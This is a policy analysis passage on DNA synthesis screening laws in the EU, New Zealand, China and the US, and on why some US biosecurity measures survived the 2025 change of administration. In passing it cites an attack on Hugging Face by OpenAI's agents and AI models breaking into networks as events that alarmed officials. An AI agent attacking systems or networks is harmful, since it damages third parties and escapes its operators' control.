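The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act on December 16, 2025. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Businesses would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop synthesizers would need built-in screening, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

National governments would enforce the rules by auditing suppliers, and would scrutinize riskier ones more closely. Hopkins puts the maximum penalty at 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. A supplier with revenue of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €10 million, far more than under S. 3741 or for a year of violations in California. Because the maximum rises with revenue, a large supplier would also find it harder to treat fines as a business expense. The weak point may be uneven enforcement, since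 some member states will have much more expertise in DNA synthesis than others.

None of this binds anyone yet. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the act in 2027, and lawmakers could still change it.

The EU is further ahead on AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes biological weapons among them. The US federal government asks for similar work only under voluntary agreements. But a legal duty to test does not by itself make developers' results comparable.

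### New Zealand and China

New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, require suppliers to get official approval, and make it an offence for them to break the rules. The bill has stalled over its reforms to the country's rules on genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial than screening. California's bill dealt with screening alone and passed almost without dissent.

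China has no national screening requirement, although it has about a third of the world's DNA providers. Some of the largest companies with Chinese links screen voluntarily. ChinaTalk reports that BGI joined the industry consortium in 2017 and that GenScript is also a member. It also suggests that a few sections of China's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for screening, but they fall short of a binding rule.

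ChinaTalk argues that China has even more reason than the United States to screen DNA orders. Chinese AI models do about as well as leading Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that could be misused, but they have much weaker safeguards, and many are free to download. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. It argues that each country could adopt screening for its own reasons without having to trust the other, whereas under an arms control treaty, a country that complies can lose out if the other cheats. There is no public sign that the two governments have taken up the idea.

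### How these measures compare with Washington's

| Government | Who is bound | In force in December 2026? | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2026 screening policy) | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Being phased in until October 2027 | NIST tests suppliers and software; grant holders can lose funding |
| California (AB 1864) | Companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state or sell them there | No; from January 2027, with a stricter stage that October | The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 a day |
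| United Kingdom | Nobody | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | None |
| European Union (Biotech Act) | Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | No; adoption expected in 2027 | National audits; fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue |
| New Zealand | Suppliers | No; the bill has stalled | Official approval, and offences for breaking the rules |
| China | Nobody | No national rule | None; some companies follow the industry protocol |

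### Could American rules spread abroad?

Hopkins's argument that foreign companies will screen orders to keep their American customers depends on the size of the US market, which accounts for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. She estimates that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because companies that adopt screening for American customers may use it for others too. She sees this as a substitute for diplomacy, particularly with China, where mistrust makes it hard for governments to share information about suspicious buyers.

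That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than it fits the policy the White House adopted in November. If about three-quarters of American customers receive federal funds, and they buy as much as other customers, the policy directly affects 23 to 30 percent of global purchases. The true share may be lower, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers and many use their own money. A foreign supplier could also choose to screen only its federally funded American orders.

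Hopkins points to Chinese companies such as BGI as evidence that suppliers abroad will accept American-style screening. But BGI joined the consortium seven years before the first federal funding condition, so that condition can't explain its decision. The BIOSECURE Act could even weaken BGI's incentive to screen. If the White House's list of Chinese companies names BGI, as earlier drafts of the act did, the company could lose federally funded customers however carefully it screens.

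The main objection is that dangerous orders will go elsewhere. Zakaria and colleagues warn that a buyer can look for the country with the weakest checks, so protection depends on the least strict supplier available. Much of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America has no screening requirement.

Both arguments can be right, because they are about different buyers. American purchasing power could bring screening to a large share of ordinary orders, including some from careless or impulsive people who would give up if refused. It would do much less to stop a patient attacker willing to search for a supplier with no American customers. That is a good reason to want screening in more countries, but it doesn't justify the United States waiting for them to act first.

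Strict American standards could also discourage some foreign suppliers from screening at all. Zakaria and colleagues found that most countries without rules had no policy on screening, or had suppliers that lacked money and clear instructions, but had not rejected it. If certification required the most advanced software from the start, a small company might not try. They suggest first requiring cheap checks against recognized lists, a verified institutional email address and a named person responsible for suspicious orders, then adding harder requirements later.

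Hopkins also proposes tax incentives for American screening companies and export financing to help them sell abroad. She compares this to drug testing, where strict US standards created early demand for American firms, which then found customers in other countries. Such companies could make screening easier for foreign suppliers, but a supplier with no legal duty to screen and no American customers would still need a reason to pay for it.

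## Why did some recommendations survive the change of administration?

After January 2025, the measures that did best placed duties on DNA suppliers and scientists or were voluntary for AI developers. Measures that compelled AI developers, or relied on the White House to keep specialist staff, did worst. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and participants and analysts offer several explanations for it.

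| Measure | Who carries the burden | Basis in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening as a funding condition | Suppliers and grantees | White House policy | Replaced, 15 months late |
| Government tests of AI models | AI developers who agree to them | Voluntary agreements | Continued and expanded |
| Reporting duty for large AI models | AI developers, by order | Executive order | Ended on the first day |
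| Pandemic office | The White House | Statute | Emptied, then thinly restaffed |
| NSC biosecurity staff | The White House | The president's discretion | Emptied, then partly restaffed |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | The White House | None | Never created |

### Support from industry

AEI argues that the leading DNA companies want common rules, so industry resistance is not what holds back screening. Hopkins also credits industry support, along with national security concerns in both parties and a series of incidents, including the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas. She counts 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with 3 between 2006 and 2018.

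Her count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it measures attention better than rules. Only 4 of the 18 items came after Trump took office. The list omits the AI Action Plan, but even with the plan included, the pace was slower than in Biden's last two years. The evidence of industry support also has some selection bias. For example, the interviews for the paper *Competitive Compliance* were with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favor of legislation.

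Support wasn't enough to get the new screening policy out on time. It helped the proposed biotechnology office even less, though that office had sponsors in both parties. In November 2026 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, was still asking for a White House office of this kind, according to BioSpace's *BIO pitches US plan to beat China in biotech ‘space race’* (2026).

The office also had an argument about China. That argument helped the BIOSECURE Act and the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology, become part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The Treasury Department announced a proposed rule on biotechnology investments under the COINS Act in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

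The office seems to have lacked a president who wanted it. The industry group addressed its request to the administration, and presidents can organize much of their own staff without a new law. Screening also had a head start because a framework already existed and many companies were already checking orders, while the office would have started from nothing.

### Little cost to AI developers

ChinaTalk points out that screening requires little of AI developers because DNA suppliers do the work. The signatories of the June 2026 open letter, who included the heads of several AI companies, called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

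The two measures on AI models are a fairly good test of whether the burden on developers affected which recommendations survived. Both gave the government information about dangerous capabilities, and they applied to some of the same companies. The compulsory measure ended on Trump's first day in office, while the voluntary agreements grew from two companies to five. But the pandemic office required nothing of AI developers and still lost all its staff. A light burden may spare a measure from opposition, but it doesn't give anyone in the White House a reason to work on it.

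A related explanation is that the new administration distrusted anything called AI safety. When Trump returned to office, his team focused on removing barriers to AI development, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a *Washington Post* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing institute. Advocates changed their language too, and Weathers described American "dominance" in DNA synthesis as both a competitive advantage and a vulnerability.

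However, the institute kept testing models for biological risk under its new name, which suggests that officials objected to the label and to mandates more than to the tests. Distrust of AI safety also can't explain what happened to the pandemic office or to Biden's policy on high-risk research, since neither was mainly about AI.

### Concern about laboratory accidents

Screening returned in an order that covers biological research and does not mention AI. The order mostly concerns gain-of-function experiments, and the administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work. Screening could therefore continue as part of a policy the president already wanted.

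NIH director Jay Bhattacharya explained the reasoning behind the July 2026 research policy in *The Wall Street Journal*. Nextgov quotes him as saying that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical enterprise must assess its risks, and that "researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable". The last principle also fits the harsher penalties in the new screening rules. It is reasonable to infer that the shared order helped screening survive, though no official has said so on record.

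The research policy was closer to the administration's own concerns than screening was, but it still came about ten months late. There are some signs that it mattered more to the administration, though. NIH acted on the order's passages about dangerous research within two days and told scientists nothing about buying DNA. OSTP published the research policy more than three months before the screening policy, although the screening policy was due first.

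### Did a statute protect anything?

NTI warns that a later administration can revise the 2026 screening policy because it is only executive policy. According to Jones Day (2026), the administration also acknowledges in its research policy that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function work by American entities, and it directs an interagency group to consider new regulations and laws. A policy's legal form therefore matters a great deal for reaching people who take no federal money.

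Whether a recommendation was written into law has been a poor guide to whether it survived. Congress created the pandemic office by law, while the NSC's biosecurity staff served at the president's discretion. An article excerpted in Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook* reports that the pandemic office had fallen from about 20 people to none and that the head of the NSC's biosecurity directorate had recently resigned. Both the office and the NSC then got new officials in July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak. The statute made no visible difference to when the office lost its staff or when it was staffed again.

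The law may still have helped a little, because the administration had an office to revive. In his first term, Trump closed the NSC's biosecurity office outright, and Biden had to re-establish it. But some advocates of stronger biodefense did not think the separate pandemic office worked well. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that the office had divided pandemic preparedness from other biodefense work, and that staff cuts left too few officials for either.

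### Committees and the lack of a crisis

Hopkins blames congressional gridlock and conflicts over jurisdiction for holding up even bills with support from both parties. The House's two screening bills seem to support her explanation, since they went to different committees and only the voluntary standards bill passed. But that bill also requires much less of companies, which may explain its passage better than the committee it went to.

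The comparison is better in the Senate, where the Commerce Committee has both the voluntary bill and the mandatory S. 3741. Neither had advanced by early December. This is weak evidence because the voluntary bill had been there for less than five months, but a difference in jurisdiction can't be the reason neither advanced. An earlier screening bill got into the Senate's 2023 pandemic preparedness package, according to AEI, but that did not produce a screening requirement.

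In *Why aren't we mandating nucleic acid screening yet?*, the Substack commentator quintic offers a simpler explanation, which is that passing a law takes sustained effort and no crisis has made this one urgent. That fits the Senate's inaction better than jurisdiction does, but it is hard to test because it could apply to nearly any stalled bill.

### Why was the screening policy 15 months late?

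The only official reason on the public record comes from an unnamed White House official, who told *The Washington Post* by email in August 2026 that the administration was working to strengthen Biden's policy. The official called that policy inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it, and did not answer questions about the administration's own staffing.

That has some merit as a reason for replacing the 2024 framework, because the framework let companies vouch for themselves. It is a weaker reason for taking 15 months to do so, because the finished policy left much of the difficult technical work for NIST to do later.

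Officials said little before then. In his June 2026 letter, Ossoff asked OSTP to give a release date and identify any extra legal authority it needed, with answers due by July 17. The policy appeared almost four months after that date. Legis1 reports that as of July the Congressional Research Service could not determine the status of either the screening policy or the research policy. All other explanations for the delay are inferences or come from people outside the administration.

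The best-supported explanation is the loss of staff. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, former officials told the *Post*. Under Trump, at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The administration relied on a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject, and an Air Force doctor. One former official said the administration had "kneecapped themselves" in making policy that would last.

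These former officials were anonymous, and all had worked for Biden, though most had also worked for Trump. But the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service that supported the research policy's aims, also suggested that "staffing shakeups and controversy" might help explain why the policy was late, in The Western Journal's *Deep State Turns Blind Eye to Trump's Ban on Gain-Of-Function Research*. Gerald Parker, who had led the drafting of the May 2025 order while at the pandemic office, confirmed that he had left that summer for personal reasons. A former official also said that HHS had eliminated an ASPR office that handled biosecurity.

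The same story mentions the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, which may have added to the delay but began about two months after OSTP missed its deadline for the screening framework. The story also describes how NIH officials resisted stricter White House oversight of gain-of-function research in 2016. A similar dispute might have slowed the 2025 research policy, but there is no direct evidence that one delayed the screening framework.

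By comparison, the June 2026 order on AI and hacking gave agencies 60 days to develop a voluntary framework, and they finished in about that time. The White House could evidently meet a deadline when the subject was urgent and the NSA had specialists to do the work. Screening had neither advantage for most of 2025. The two causes are hard to separate, because an administration more worried about biosecurity would probably have kept more of the staff.

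### Did AI incidents revive interest in 2026?

The *Post* says the administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when new AI models proved able to break into computer networks. ChinaTalk similarly says that events such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made officials take AI risks more seriously.

By August, OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risk, according to a person familiar with the meetings. That month, *Politico* reported that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. The screening policy came out less than three months later.

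The timing suggests that the alarm helped get the policy finished. The alarm can't have prompted the policy, because Trump had ordered it in May 2025 and the AI Action Plan had repeated the idea in July. Warnings about biology alone hadn't been enough to get it finished. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in July 2025 to discuss using its systems for biological defense, and OSTP still missed its screening deadline the following month.

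The alarm was also mostly about hacking, and the June 2026 order did not cover biology. Ebola is at least as likely as the AI incidents to explain the new appointments at the pandemic office and the NSC. The AI incidents may have mattered most for measures that were already under way and needed a senior official to finish them.

### Did the change of administration matter less than it seems?

Many of these measures were weak before Trump returned to office. Epstein and colleagues describe American screening policy since 2002 as "a progression of reactive steps", mostly voluntary, by government and private groups. In January 2025, neither stage of the 2024 framework had taken effect, and the Commerce Department apparently had no final rule on reporting. The Homeland Security weapons office was still operating after its original authorization had expired. The two bodies that the biotechnology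 commission would soon propose did not exist, and Congress had not passed a screening law under Biden.

Despite the staff cuts, biosecurity spending across several departments fell only slightly from its 2024 peak in Trump's first year, the *Post* reported, citing the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank. The administration did propose further spending cuts.

This argument works well for legislation and new offices, where there was little to lose, but less well for screening. The funding condition was due to start 14 weeks after the inauguration, and at least one agency had already told its grant officers how to apply it. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* concludes that the May 2025 order created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. Earlier weakness also cannot explain why the White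 House went from as many as 30 biosecurity staff to, at times, none.

If NIST is ready by October 2027, the change will have left federally funded laboratories without a weak rule for about two and a half years before a stronger one replaces it. The weak rule might not have achieved much, because some companies that claimed to follow it did not screen well enough, according to the Institute for Progress essay.
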